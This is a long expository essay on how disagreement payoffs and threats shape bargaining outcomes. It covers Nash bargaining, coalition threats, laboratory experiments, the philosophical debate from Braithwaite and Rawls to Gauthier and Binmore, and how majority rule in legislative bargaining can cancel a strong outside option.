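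Suppose two people are dividing 100, their disagreement payoffs are 30 and 0, and each failed proposal carries a 10 per cent risk of breakdown. If the talks continue, they expect 65 and 35 on average. The first person can therefore expect 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 30 = 61.5 if she refuses an offer, and the second can expect 0.9 × 35 = 31.5. Each proposer offers the other that amount, so the first person gets 68.5 when she proposes and 61.5 when she does not, which averages to the 65 she expected. If the risk were 1 per cent, her two payoffs would be closer together, but the average would still be 65. The disagreement payoff of 30 therefore has its full effect even when the risk of breakdown is tiny, although it would have no effect if she merely had the right to leave and take 30.

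The difference can be large for a small group. Suppose the minority in the division example has a fallback of 40. It would get 58 if it received the 40 automatically when the talks collapsed, but only 40 if it had to leave the group and build project B elsewhere to get it. A right to leave and build a version of B worth 20 would not help the minority, since it already gets 30.

### Coalitions that can walk away

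With more than two parties, some may be able to leave together. Ray and Vohra ask how this should affect a Nash bargain. Their solution subtracts each person's individual disagreement payoff as usual, but uses the payoffs a coalition could obtain on its own only to rule out outcomes. A coalition blocks an outcome if it can credibly make all its members better off by leaving, and the solution is the unblocked outcome with the largest Nash product. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend the result to unequal bargaining weights.

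Consider a version of their main example, in which three people can share 100 if they all agree. The first two could get 80 as a pair, while nobody can get anything alone and no other pair can either. Without the pair's threat, each person would get a third. The result with the threat depends on how the theory treats it:

| Treatment of the pair's threat | First person | Second person | Third person |
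|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference (the pre-kernel, an older solution) | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Rule out any outcome that gives the pair less than 80 in total | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Let the pair threaten only with its own Nash bargain, 40 each | 40 | 30 | 30 |

In the last case, the roles of the first and second person can also be reversed. Ray and Vohra prefer this treatment because it holds the pair to the same standard as the whole group. If the two left, they would have to bargain with each other and settle on 40 each. Giving one of them 40 is therefore enough to keep the pair from leaving, since that person would gain nothing by leaving.

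This restriction helps the third person a great deal. The obvious objection is that the second person, who gets only 30, could offer the first 45 of the pair's 80 and keep 35, so both would be better off leaving. The theory excludes this offer because it assumes that the two would always split their 80 equally. The assumption matters even more if the pair can take the whole 100, as a majority can under majority rule. The third person then gets 25 if the pair must divide its winnings equally, but nothing if it can divide them however it likes.

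Ray and Vohra derive the rule that coalition threats act as constraints from an additional axiom, rather than simply assuming it. The axiom concerns choices between two outcomes that no coalition blocks. If the solution includes one of them, it must still include that outcome when each person's payoffs in both outcomes are multiplied by a suitably chosen factor above 1 and the coalitions' threats stay the same. Without such threats, the axiom follows from scale invariance.

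One of their examples shows how the axiom rules out subtracting threat payoffs. Suppose the possible payoffs are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and the first two people could get a total of 2 by leaving together. A rule that subtracts their average threat payoff of 1 from each of their payoffs, then multiplies all three numbers, gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for the first outcome and 1 × 1 × 4 = 4 for the second, so it selects both. If the payoffs in both outcomes double while the threat payoff stays at 1, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, so the rule selects only the second. Any other factors above 1 also break the tie in favour of the second outcome, which violates the axiom. Ray and Vohra regard the axiom as weak because it has an effect only when two outcomes tie, but it is less clear why someone who thinks coalitions deserve credit for their threats should accept it.

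The result matters for a group that is strong only when its members act together. Suppose each of the 30 would get nothing alone, but together they could leave and build a version of B worth 40. If all 100 people are parties to the bargain, the group's threat is a constraint and project B gets 40. If the 30 form a single party with a disagreement payoff of 40 and a weight of 0.3, project B gets 58.

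Vohra and Ray also draw a moral lesson they call a "pragmatic ethic". Split-the-difference suggests that people should first set aside what they could get on their own and then share the rest. The alternative is to make total payoffs as equal as possible and depart from equality only when some coalition would otherwise leave.

### Risk aversion and poverty

The surplus-splitting formula assumes that each party's utility rises in proportion to money. If it does not, shares can be unequal even when everyone's disagreement payoff is 0 and the weights are equal. Suppose one person's utility is the amount of money x that she receives, and the other's is the square root of what is left. The Nash product is

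x × √(100 − x)

The logarithm of the Nash product is ln x + ½ ln(100 − x), which is largest where 1/x = 1/(2(100 − x)). The first person therefore gets 66.7 and the second 33.3.

The square root represents risk aversion. The second person would be as happy with 25 for certain as with an even chance of 100 or nothing, whereas the first would want 50. The second person would therefore give up more to avoid a small risk that the talks fail, which the first can exploit. In the formula, the square root has the same effect as halving the second person's bargaining weight, so the 66.7 to 33.3 split alone would not show whether she was cautious or had less weight.

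Risk aversion tends to hurt the poor because the same sum matters more to someone with little else. Suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, and she bargains over 100 with somebody so rich that his utility is practically proportional to the money at stake. With equal weights, she gets about 45 if she already has savings of 100, about 34 if she has 10, and about 23 if she has 1. Her utility function is the same in all three cases, and only her savings differ. A poor person will often have a worse disagreement payoff too, which may reduce her share further.

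In a simple division of money, the cautious party makes the concession. But if the deal itself is a gamble that could leave a party worse off than no deal, a cautious party may need better terms before it will sign.

### What happens in experiments

The 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues compared split-the-difference with deal-me-out. The two rules differ most clearly when a player's outside option is positive but smaller than the share she would get anyway, as with the option of 30 above. Under deal-me-out, such an option has no effect, and this prediction performed well against the conventional split-the-difference prediction. The result favours deal-me-out for options that a player can take only by leaving, but it does not show that payoffs during a deadlock are irrelevant.

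Both rules predict that the parties will reach a deal whenever one would benefit them, but this prediction is less secure. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (1995), Binmore, Prouix and colleagues studied a game in which two players move simultaneously. One claims part of a sum of money, and the other either makes a claim or opts out. A player who opts out receives a fixed payment, and the other receives nothing. If both make claims that fit within the total, each gets their claim plus half of what is left over, but if the claims exceed the total, both get nothing. Players usually made a claim when the payment for opting out was small, but often opted out when it was larger. The paper's explanation is that trial and error is better at teaching people to claim large shares than to leave enough for the other side. A good outside option may therefore prevent a deal that both players would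 have preferred.

The effect of the right to leave also depends on who has it. In *Opting Out*, Sloof (2005) compared two forms of alternating-offer bargaining. In one, only the person who receives an offer can opt out. In the other, the proposer can also leave after a rejection. In the second form, the proposer may leave before the other person can make a counter-offer, so theory predicts that the first proposer will get much more. The results fit the predictions once Sloof allowed for a significant fraction of participants who disliked inequality.

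Even when disagreement payoffs matter, they may matter less than the surplus-splitting formula implies. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), people bargained repeatedly against changing opponents. Their disagreement payoffs were random and unequal and varied from game to game, and both players knew these payoffs and the total to be divided. The players made simultaneous demands in one version and bargained without a fixed procedure in the other. In both versions, they responded only about half as much as theory predicted to changes in their own or their opponent's disagreement payoff. If two people share 100 and have disagreement payoffs of 40 and 0, the formula gives 70 to 30, but half the predicted response would give 60 to 40.

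The result was similar in early and late rounds, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Moderate changes in the stakes made little difference. Anbarci and Feltovich also show that standard models in which people maximise their own expected utility cannot explain the result, even with risk aversion. A model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, had mixed success at best. A simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff could explain the main results.

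This restraint helps a party with a poor fallback and limits what a party with a good one can gain. It may be weaker outside the laboratory. The participants knew that chance had set their disagreement payoffs, and they had no history of conflict with each other. A majority that believes it has earned its position, or dislikes the minority, may hold back less. An arbitrator who calculates the Nash solution from the parties' disagreement payoffs removes the restraint, because the formula gives threat advantage its full effect.

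## Is it unjust for a bargain to reward threats?

Philosophers have argued about threat advantage since *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite 1955) used game theory to arbitrate between two neighbours who disturb each other, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist. Braithwaite gave the trumpeter more evenings than the pianist because the trumpeter had less to fear if they failed to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) credits him as the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem.

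### The trumpeter and the pianist

Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano. Each likes it best when he plays alone. If they both play, the result is a din, which Luke likes even less than silence. Matthew prefers the din. The following utilities fit these preferences and lead to Braithwaite's answer:

| What happens in an evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 3 |
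| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |

Braithwaite needed a common unit to compare the two men's gains. Suppose one man switches from the strategy that guarantees him the most to the one that most limits the other, who sticks to his own safest strategy. Braithwaite assumed that this switch is worth the same to both men, which here makes one of Matthew's units equal to 0.8 of Luke's. If the talks fail, each man does best relative to the other by playing every evening, so both play every evening. From that outcome, the arbitrator raises both men's payoffs by equal amounts until no further joint gain is possible. Matthew gets 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke gets 17.

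Matthew's nine extra evenings depend on measuring gains from the noise. If the arbitrator measured equal gains from silence instead, Luke would get 26 evenings and Matthew 17. The Nash solution, which doesn't use a common unit, is much worse for Luke. If t is the fraction of evenings on which Luke plays, the Nash product measured from the noise is (3 + 3t) × (8 − 7t), which is largest when he plays one evening in 14.

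Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that Matthew gets more time only because he minds the noise less. Suppose instead that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Matthew can have everything he wants by drumming every evening, and Luke has nothing to offer him. By Braithwaite's method, it would be fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes. Rawls concluded, "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." He did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how amoral egoists might behave.

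### Why threat advantage might be unjust

Most people would probably share Rawls's reaction to the drummer, but it is harder to say what is wrong with rewarding threats in general. Bargaining strength affects wages, house prices and treaties, and few people think this makes all of them unjust. A tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes treats morality as a set of rules that benefits everyone. If the strong must benefit too, it may seem that the rules have to reflect their strength.

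Rawls's objection can rest on the claim that no-deal outcomes are morally arbitrary:

1. In a bargain, people with better no-deal outcomes get larger shares.
2. How well people would do without a deal depends on luck, such as their talents, their inheritance or how much noise they can stand.
3. Differences that depend on luck should not affect people's shares.
4. Therefore, it is unjust to divide things by bargaining strength.

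The third step is the controversial one. A similar step appears in the reconstruction of Rawls in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* (Fisher and McClennen, 2011), which says that if talents, endowments and interests are morally arbitrary, then the initial distribution should be equal. Someone could accept that Matthew is merely lucky to tolerate noise and still deny that anyone has to make up for it. *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice* (Heath, 2006) asks whether a social contract must compensate people for natural inequalities or only add equal gains from cooperation to what they already have. If two people share 100 and could get 40 and 0 alone, equal gains give them 70 and 30, while full compensation gives them 50 each.

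The second step also fails in some cases. A minority may have a good fallback because it saved for years, which is not just luck. And if an arbitrator must ignore Matthew's tolerance of noise because it is luck, the arbitrator should also ignore Luke's love of quiet, and would then have little left to base a decision on.

Another version of the argument starts from what people can justify to one another:

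1. A principle of justice must be one that free and equal people could acknowledge to each other.
2. People who would suffer badly without a deal have no reason to acknowledge a principle that divides things by threat advantage, except that they are in no position to refuse.
3. Therefore, it is not a principle of justice.

Rawls describes a procedure that supports the second step. People who want to complain about their institutions must first agree on the principles for judging complaints. Those principles will bind them in later circumstances they cannot foresee, so nobody can choose a principle to suit their present position. They have to choose as if an enemy would assign them their place in society.

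This version seems stronger, and it explains why arbitrariness matters. If Matthew tells Luke that he minds the noise less than Luke does, he only reminds Luke who would lose a quarrel. He gives Luke no reason to think he deserves fewer evenings. If Matthew had worked all day and could practise only at night, he could offer a reason that Luke might accept even if their positions were reversed.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people are uncertain about their future power. A person who expects to be strong in some disputes and weak in others has good reason to reject threat advantage, but a member of a secure majority may be confident of staying strong. In 1958 Rawls assumed that people were equal enough in power that none could normally dominate the others. He later removed the majority's confidence by putting people behind a veil of ignorance, where they do not know their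 own position. But the veil is justified only if we already think that people should choose principles as equals. The argument therefore shows that threat advantage conflicts with treating people as free and equal, but it will not persuade a powerful person who sees no reason to treat them that way.

### Starting from equality

Rawls did not reject mutual advantage altogether. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls's later work requires fair terms to benefit everyone compared with an equal division, not just compared with the status quo in a society where luck has made property very unequal. Measuring gains from that status quo would preserve the bargaining advantages that past injustices had produced.

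An equal starting point removes threat advantage but does not determine how to share the gains. Suppose that an equal division between two groups of the same size would give everyone 10, and that two other schemes would make everyone better off. The first would give members of the worse-off group 20 and members of the better-off group 30. The second would give them 15 and 60. Rawls's difference principle favours the arrangement that is best for the least advantaged, so it selects the first scheme. Nash bargaining between the two groups selects the second, because the product of the gains is 5 × 50 = 250 under that scheme and 10 × 20 = 200 under the first.

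Rawls argues that the parties would move away from equality as long as everyone gained, and stop where any further step would hurt the worse-off. Otsuka objects that they have no reason to move in small steps. They could compare equality directly with a distribution that gives the worse-off 15 and the better-off 60, find that everyone gains, and then refuse to move to 20 and 30 because that would hurt the better-off. Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but on the ground that it matters whether particular people are worse off than they could have been.

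Rawls's objection to Braithwaite is therefore compatible with some uses of Nash bargaining. In the division example, if an unspent budget is worth 0 to both camps, neither has a threat advantage, and the 70 to 30 split reflects only the sizes of the camps. We would need some other argument to show that this split is unfair.

### Consent without an alternative

The economist Amartya Sen objected that a bargaining solution may predict what a desperate worker will accept without showing that the terms are fair. Suppose an employer and a worker can share 100 if they reach a deal. Without one, the employer would have 80 and the worker would have nothing. With equal bargaining weights, the Nash solution gives the employer 90 and the worker 10. Each gains 10 and so has good reason to sign, but the gains are equal only because we measure the worker's gain from destitution.

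The worker's agreement to the contract shows only that 10 is better for her than nothing. She chose the job sensibly, but she would have chosen almost any job. A defender of the contract could appeal to the principle that governments should not stop adults from making voluntary agreements that harm nobody else. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, argues that this principle is ambiguous, because we cannot apply it without knowing what counts as voluntary.

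Objecting to the contract's terms doesn't mean the government should forbid the contract, because a ban alone would leave the worker with nothing. A remedy would have to improve the terms or give her something better to fall back on.

Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) begins with Braithwaite's neighbours and uses them to distinguish two ideas of justice. If justice is mutual advantage, just terms are those that self-interested people would accept, given what each could get without a deal. If justice is impartiality, the terms must be acceptable to people regardless of their bargaining strength. *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128*, an Il Sole 24 Ore column on Barry, objects to the first idea because the weaker party will never reject an agreement that makes it even slightly better off, so terms extorted from a party in need can pass a test of mutual benefit.

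Mutual advantage and impartiality might not be competing accounts of justice if they answer different questions. Mutual advantage could explain why people find it worthwhile to be just, and impartiality could specify what justice requires. Wolff (1996) raises a similar doubt about Barry's later book, *Justice as Impartiality*, which adds justice as reciprocity as a third theory. He asks what the theories are competing over and whether we should want to choose only one.

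### Does an agreement have to reflect power to last?

Even Ken Binmore, an economist who defends bargaining theory as a basis for the social contract, agrees with some of this criticism. In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) writes that the Nash solution "has no merit as an ethical concept". He argues that ethical decisions require comparing different people's utilities, which Nash's axioms exclude. He treats the solution as a prediction of what self-interested people would agree to under ideal conditions, and he thinks whether we like the result is as irrelevant as whether we like the fact that 2 + 2 = 4.

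Binmore nevertheless wants to reach an egalitarian conclusion like Rawls's, using only rational self-interest. An agreement that ignores power will not last, because the strong will break it if they would do better by breaking it and nothing stops them. No one outside society enforces its basic terms, and Binmore insists that a theorist who relies on a binding promise or threat must explain what makes it binding.

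In the example of the two musicians, Matthew gets 3 on Luke's evenings if he keeps quiet and 2 if he plays. Luke gets 4 on Matthew's evenings if he keeps quiet and 1 if he plays. So neither man gains by breaking the schedule, however they divide the evenings. A schedule of 26 evenings for Luke and 17 for Matthew would be as stable as Braithwaite's, so stability gives us no reason to prefer his. Matthew could threaten to play on Luke's evenings until he gets more of them, but he would lose a point each time he carried out the threat, and by Binmore's own standard he would have to explain why Luke should believe him.

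The drummer, by contrast, gains by drumming on the violinist's evenings, so a schedule that gives the violinist any time will collapse unless something else restrains the drummer, such as a landlord or a noise law. Binmore's warning is correct here, and an arbitrator who ignored it would not help the violinist. But if the city then passed a noise law, an equal schedule would become stable, and it would be strange to say that the law also made it fair, since the violinist had the same complaint before the law, when nobody could do anything about it.

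Stability shows that an arrangement is feasible, but not that it is fair. Feasibility still matters in choosing between arrangements. If the 70 would soon overturn a 50-50 settlement but would respect an 80-20 one, the second may protect the 30 better. The 30 can accept it for that reason without agreeing that they deserve only 20.

### What reason do the strong have to comply?

*Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier 1979) starts with a man who takes the largest piece of cake. When somebody complains that this isn't fair, he replies that he wanted the largest piece and got it. David Gauthier, a philosopher in the Hobbesian tradition, wants to give such a person a reason to accept limits on what he takes, without assuming that he cares about fairness or other people.

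His main example is pollution. Suppose there are five factories. Clean waste disposal costs a factory 3, while discharging waste into the air is free but does damage worth 1 to each of the five. An owner who considers only his own costs will pollute, since 1 is less than 3. If all five pollute, each loses 5, but if all five dispose of their waste cleanly, each loses only 3. They would all benefit from an agreement not to pollute. But each would do best if the others kept it and he did not, because he would then lose only 1.

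Gauthier therefore has to explain both what rational people would agree to and why they would keep the agreement. To answer the first question, he considers each person's range, from what she would get without a deal to the most she could get while leaving the others no worse off than without one. He argues that rational bargainers minimize the largest proportion of this range that anyone has to give up. If two people share 100 and have no-deal payoffs of 40 and 0, their ranges run from 40 to 100 and from 0 to 60. Each gives up half, and they end with 70 and 30, as they would under the Nash solution with equal weights. Gauthier's rule therefore also rewards a high no-deal payoff, although he limits the threats that can contribute to it.

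An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes Gauthier's answer to the second problem, from *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A person who wants to do as well as possible may do better overall as a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with other cooperators even when cheating would benefit her more. The factory owners would each lose 3 if they all had this disposition, and 5 if none did. The disposition works only if people can tell who else has it, since a constrained maximiser has no reason to cooperate with a cheat.

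Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't justify one split over another. The employer in Sen's case has a reason to keep any deal that leaves him with more than 80, and the worker has a reason to keep any deal that leaves her with more than 0. Both could comply with a split of 81 to 19 or of 99 to 1. Gauthier needs his separate argument about equal concessions to choose between them, which takes the no-deal payoffs as given.

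The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that morality sometimes forbids agreements that would benefit everyone involved. Selling oneself into slavery might benefit both the buyer and a seller with debts to pay, but most people think it is wrong. Gauthier could reply that his theory covers only distributive justice. He accepts that it gives no foundation for the other constraints in traditional morality and concludes that our moral concepts are outdated. Readers who are more certain that slavery is wrong than that Gauthier is right about rationality will reject that conclusion.

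On compliance, Rawls holds that people who knowingly accept the benefits of a practice they acknowledge as fair owe it to the others, as a matter of fair play, to follow its rules. This duty will not persuade the man with the cake, and Gauthier's theory is more ambitious here. But the man's indifference doesn't show that he took a fair share. If he would accept no less than half the cake, we learn how much he must be given to cooperate.

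### Is majority rule force by numbers?

Rawls's objection to Braithwaite applies to majority voting too, though supporters of majority rule might take his side. The 70 who vote the whole budget to project A need nothing from the 30, just as the drummer needs nothing from the violinist. A critic could describe this as "to each according to his numbers", since the 70 get their way because there are more of them.

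Rawls's principles apply to voting too. Rawls allows an inequality only if it works to the advantage of every party, and he denies that larger gains for some people can outweigh the losses of others. He applies this test to continuing practices rather than to single decisions, so someone who loses this week's vote may still gain from the practice if she wins next week's. A persistent minority does not gain in this way, because the practice as a whole leaves it on the losing side.

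The usual reply is that people have unequal fallbacks but one vote each, however rich they are and however well they tolerate noise. Suppose that 101 people vote on a long series of issues, and each is equally likely to be on either side of every issue, independently of the others. For any given voter, the other 100 split evenly about 8 per cent of the time, and her vote then decides the issue. She wins half of the remaining votes. Everyone therefore wins about 54 per cent of the time, so no one could complain that the procedure favours somebody else.

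If a fixed group of 70 always votes against a fixed group of 30, the 70 win every time, even though each person has one vote. The voters are still equal in a real sense, since the majority cannot buy extra votes and some of the 70 may change their minds one day. But losing a vote is acceptable in large part because the losers can expect to win on other occasions, and a persistent minority cannot expect that.

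The number of people on each side is morally relevant in a way that Matthew's indifference to noise is not. Each additional supporter of project A is another person with a claim on the budget, so the 70 can give the 30 a reason for spending more on A, though that reason alone doesn't justify spending everything on it. Random dictatorship and the Nash solution with each person as a party also count everyone equally, and both give the 30 something. The equality of votes is a good argument against letting a rich minority with a fallback of 40 take 58 of the 100, but a poor one for giving nothing to a minority that has no fallback.

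Whether people would choose majority rule without knowing which camp they would join depends on their attitude to risk. With a 70 per cent chance of belonging to the majority, a person can expect an average of 70 units for her project under majority rule, 58 under a 70 to 30 split and 50 under an equal one. If she cares only about the average, she will choose majority rule. If her utility is the logarithm of the amount her project gets, she will choose 70 to 30, the Nash division. If she wants to make the worst result as good as possible, she will choose 50 to 50. Harsanyi's best-known objection to Rawls also turns on attitudes to risk. Fisher and McClennen note that he derived utilitarianism from choice under complete uncertainty, and a utilitarian who values all units equally would side with the majority.

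The reply also assumes equal votes, which themselves need a justification. Castiglione's *The logic of social cooperation for mutual advantage* discusses Albert Weale's attempt to derive democratic politics and social justice from cooperation among prudent people who seek their own advantage. Such people might well agree on equal votes if they were roughly equal in power. But if mutual advantage is the only justification, a group that the others could safely ignore would have nothing to offer in return for the vote. Justifying equal votes for that group requires the premise that Rawls used against Braithwaite, that people are entitled to terms they could accept as equals. A persistent minority can appeal to the same premise when it objects to losing every vote.

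## Does majority voting cancel the advantage of a strong outside option?

A strong fallback helps a party in a bargain because the others need its consent, but under majority rule they may not. Two people out of three can pass a division of the money that leaves out the third, however well she would have done without a deal. A strong fallback can even make her more likely to be left out, because the others would have to offer her more for her vote.

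### Proposals and votes

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modelled a legislature in which each member tries to get as much as possible for their own district. In the basic game, a randomly chosen member proposes a division of a fixed sum, and everyone votes on it. If a majority votes yes, the division takes effect and the game ends. Otherwise, another round begins with a new randomly chosen proposer.

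Suppose three members are dividing 100 and two votes are enough. Each time a proposal fails, there is a one-in-three chance that the talks collapse and everyone gets 0. The members are in identical positions, so each can expect 33.3 at the start of a round. A member who helps vote a proposal down has a two-in-three chance of reaching another round, so refusing is worth 22.2 to her. She will vote for any proposal that gives her at least that much. The proposer needs only one other vote, so she offers one member 22.2, offers the other nothing and keeps 77.8. If all three had to agree, she would have to offer 22.2 to each of the others and would keep 55.6.

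This standard solution of the game assumes that members treat each round afresh, so nobody rewards loyalty or punishes anyone for an earlier vote. If members do respond to earlier votes, many other outcomes are possible.

### The price of a vote

Miller and colleagues modified the game by giving the members different disagreement payoffs. In one of their examples, creditors in an American bankruptcy vote on a plan to keep a business running. If the plans keep failing, the court may liquidate the business, and the creditors with the highest legal priority then get more than the rest.

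In the paper's main example, three members again divide 100, with a one-in-three risk of collapse after each failed proposal. If the talks collapse, two weak members get 0 and a strong member gets 50. The results depend heavily on the voting rule:

| | Each weak member | Strong member |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement payoff | 0 | 50 |
| Lowest offer she accepts under unanimity | 11.1 | 61.1 |
| Expected payoff under unanimity | 16.7 | 66.7 |
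| Lowest offer she accepts under majority rule | 25 | 33.3 |
| Expected payoff under majority rule | 37.5 | 25 |

Under unanimity, the strong member gets her 50 plus a third of the surplus of 50, as she would in a Nash bargain with equal weights. Under majority rule, a proposer needs only one other vote. A weak proposer gives 25 to the other weak member, because the strong member would require 33.3, and keeps 75. The strong member also keeps 75 when she proposes, giving 25 to one of the weak members. She proposes a third of the time and gets nothing otherwise, so her expected payoff is 25. Each weak member gets 75 when she proposes, 25 when the other weak member proposes, and 25 half the time when the strong member proposes, so her expected payoff is 37.5.

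The strong member would accept 33.3 although her disagreement payoff is 50, because even if she defeated a proposal, the talks would probably continue and she would expect only 25. A Nash bargain could never give her less than 50, but under majority rule the others can pass a deal without her.

By the same calculation, the strong member could expect 33.3, like everyone else, if her fallback were 0. As her fallback rises from 0 to 25, her expected payoff falls from 33.3 to 25, because the weak members include her less often. Above 25, they never include her, so her expected payoff stays at 25 even if her fallback is 90.

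Miller and colleagues prove that under any rule short of unanimity, the member with the highest disagreement payoff never has the highest expected payoff if the first proposal always passes. But a small disagreement payoff can help. Suppose five people with disagreement payoffs of 0, 3, 30, 30 and 30 divide 100 by majority rule, with the same risk of collapse. The person with 3 can expect 28.6, the person with 0 can expect 25.6, and the others can expect 15.3 each. Every proposer includes the people with 0 and 3 because they will accept smaller shares than the others, and the one with 3 can demand slightly more for her vote than the one with 0.

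Fear of exclusion can lead a group to accept a deal that is worse for everyone than no deal. In another of the paper's examples, three members would each get 60 if the talks collapsed, which happens half the time after a failed proposal. A proposer keeps 53.3 and offers 46.7 to one other member, who accepts because refusing would give her an even chance of 60 or another round, in which she could expect only 33.3. The game also has a solution in which the members never agree and each ends with 60.

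### An experiment with 240 students

Miller and colleagues tested the theory with economics and business students in Bilbao. Half played under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each student played 30 games in changing groups of three. In each game, the group divided 100 tokens, and all members knew everyone's disagreement payoffs. After each failed proposal, the talks had a one-in-three chance of breaking down. The experimenters paid each student a fixed fee plus 0.30 euros per token earned in one randomly chosen game.

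| Disagreement payoffs | Rule | Predicted earnings | Average earnings | First proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 | 38% |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 | 79% |
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 | 30% |
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 | 78% |

With outside options of 0, 0 and 60, majority rule cut the strong player's earnings by half and nearly tripled those of the weak players. She also earned significantly less than they did. With outside options of 0, 20 and 40, the strongest player earned about two tokens less than the others under majority rule. This difference was not statistically significant across all games, but it was among games that ended in agreement. That makes sense because the strongest player got 40 when bargaining broke down, while the others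 got only 0 and 20.

The advantage therefore disappeared under majority rule in both conditions, but a clear disadvantage appeared only when the fallbacks were very unequal. One reason is that people were more generous than the theory assumes. With payoffs of 0, 0 and 60, weak proposers offered money only to the other weak player in 59 per cent of their proposals, only to the strong player in 6 per cent, and to both in 35 per cent. The share that excluded the strong player rose to 73 per cent in the last ten games, so the disadvantage might have grown if the students had played longer.

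Proposers also paid their allies more than predicted. In theory, a weak proposer would keep 75 and give the other weak player 25, but the most common proposal was a 60-40 split. In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) had already found that proposers had less power than the theory predicts, because their partners refused small shares.

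Under unanimity, the strong player did not get her full predicted advantage either. She averaged 58.7, although she could have secured 60 by rejecting every proposal until the talks collapsed. Weak proposers offered her only 51 on average. When she proposed 80 for herself and 10 for each of the others, close to the theoretical prediction, the proposal passed only 12 per cent of the time. Her veto protected her, but on average she gained nothing from the deal, and the weak players took all the surplus that the groups realised.

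Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by Diermeier and Gailmard (2006) that gives the main finding some support. It used a simpler game in which the first failed proposal always ended the talks. Proposers in that game also often excluded the player with the highest disagreement payoff.

The voting rule may also affect whom groups send to negotiate. In a model by Harstad (2010), which Miller and colleagues discuss, districts elect representatives who bargain over a public project. Voters tend to choose someone attached to the status quo if the project needs a large majority, because she can demand more for her vote. If a small majority is enough, they tend to choose someone who favours the project, because she is more likely to be in the winning coalition.

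### When the same people always ally

The students in Bilbao had little chance to form lasting alliances because their partners changed from game to game and no group of three met twice. A real minority may face the same majority every time, and then its willingness to accept a smaller share doesn't help if nobody is looking for an ally.

Suppose two members have disagreement payoffs of 20 and a third has 0, with the same one-in-three risk of collapse. If every proposer seeks the vote of whoever will accept the least, the weak member can expect 40 and the others 30 each. If the two stronger members instead form an alliance, they split the money 50-50 whenever one of them proposes, and they vote down everything the weak member proposes. The weak member gets nothing, since her payoff is also 0 if the talks collapse. The talks collapse one time in seven, when her proposals fail before an ally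 has had a turn, so each ally can expect 45.7.

The weak member might try to split the alliance by offering one ally a larger share. An ally who refuses can expect about 37, so a selfish ally should accept 40 if this is the last budget. But suppose the three will divide more budgets later, and one betrayal would end the alliance for good, reducing the ally's expected payoff from 45.7 to 30 in each of them. If at least four more budgets are coming, even an offer of the whole 100 would not leave the ally better off. The alliance can therefore last without any hostility toward the weak member, although hostility would make it stronger.

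Fixed blocs also make a strong fallback useless. In the division example, suppose the 70 always vote together, any of the 100 people may be chosen to propose, and the minority would get 40 if the talks collapsed while the majority would get nothing. When a majority member proposes, project A gets everything. When a minority member proposes, she has to leave 58.3 for project A, since the 70 can expect that much if they refuse, and project B gets the other 41.7. A minority member proposes only 30% of the time, so project B can expect 12.5 on average. It would get the same if the minority's fallback were 0, because the 12.5 comes entirely from the minority's chance to propose. If only the majority could propose, project B would get nothing. Under Nash bargaining by headcount, the fallback of 40 would give project B 58.

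### Do majorities shift?

Defenders of majority rule reply that coalitions rarely stay fixed. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system, because it makes an unfavourable outcome easiest to overturn. The political scientist Nicholas Miller similarly argued in 1983 that the instability of majority decisions can help keep a political system stable, since it prevents anyone from losing permanently.

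When three people divide 100 by majority vote and can reopen the decision, any division can lose to another, because somebody always has a positive share and the other two can take it from her. If two of them agree on 50 each, the excluded person can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The newly excluded person can then offer the one with 40 a better deal, and so on. A pair that expects its agreement to be overturned may prefer to include everyone from the start.

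A minority can use the same tactic if the majority is divided on something. Suppose the three-issue example had a fourth issue that the 30 do not care about. It splits the 70 into groups of 49 and 21, and all of the 70 care about it more than about the third issue. The 30 can support the 21 on the fourth issue in return for their votes on the third, and both proposals pass by 51 to 49. The 49 could respond by conceding the fourth issue to the 21, but then the 30 could offer their votes to the 49 instead. The minority is now a useful ally to both sides, although its size and the voting rule have not changed.

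Without the fourth issue, the minority cannot find the 21 extra votes it needs. Majority rule allows new coalitions to form, as McGann shows, but someone in the majority must have a reason to join one.

In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), Abizadeh argues that the usual case for majority rule overlooks the power of numbers. One common measure defines a voter's power as her chance of casting the deciding vote if everyone else votes at random, so each of the 70 and each of the 30 has the same power. But the votes are not random. A member of the majority keeps getting her way because many others want what she wants, even though her ballot is almost never decisive.

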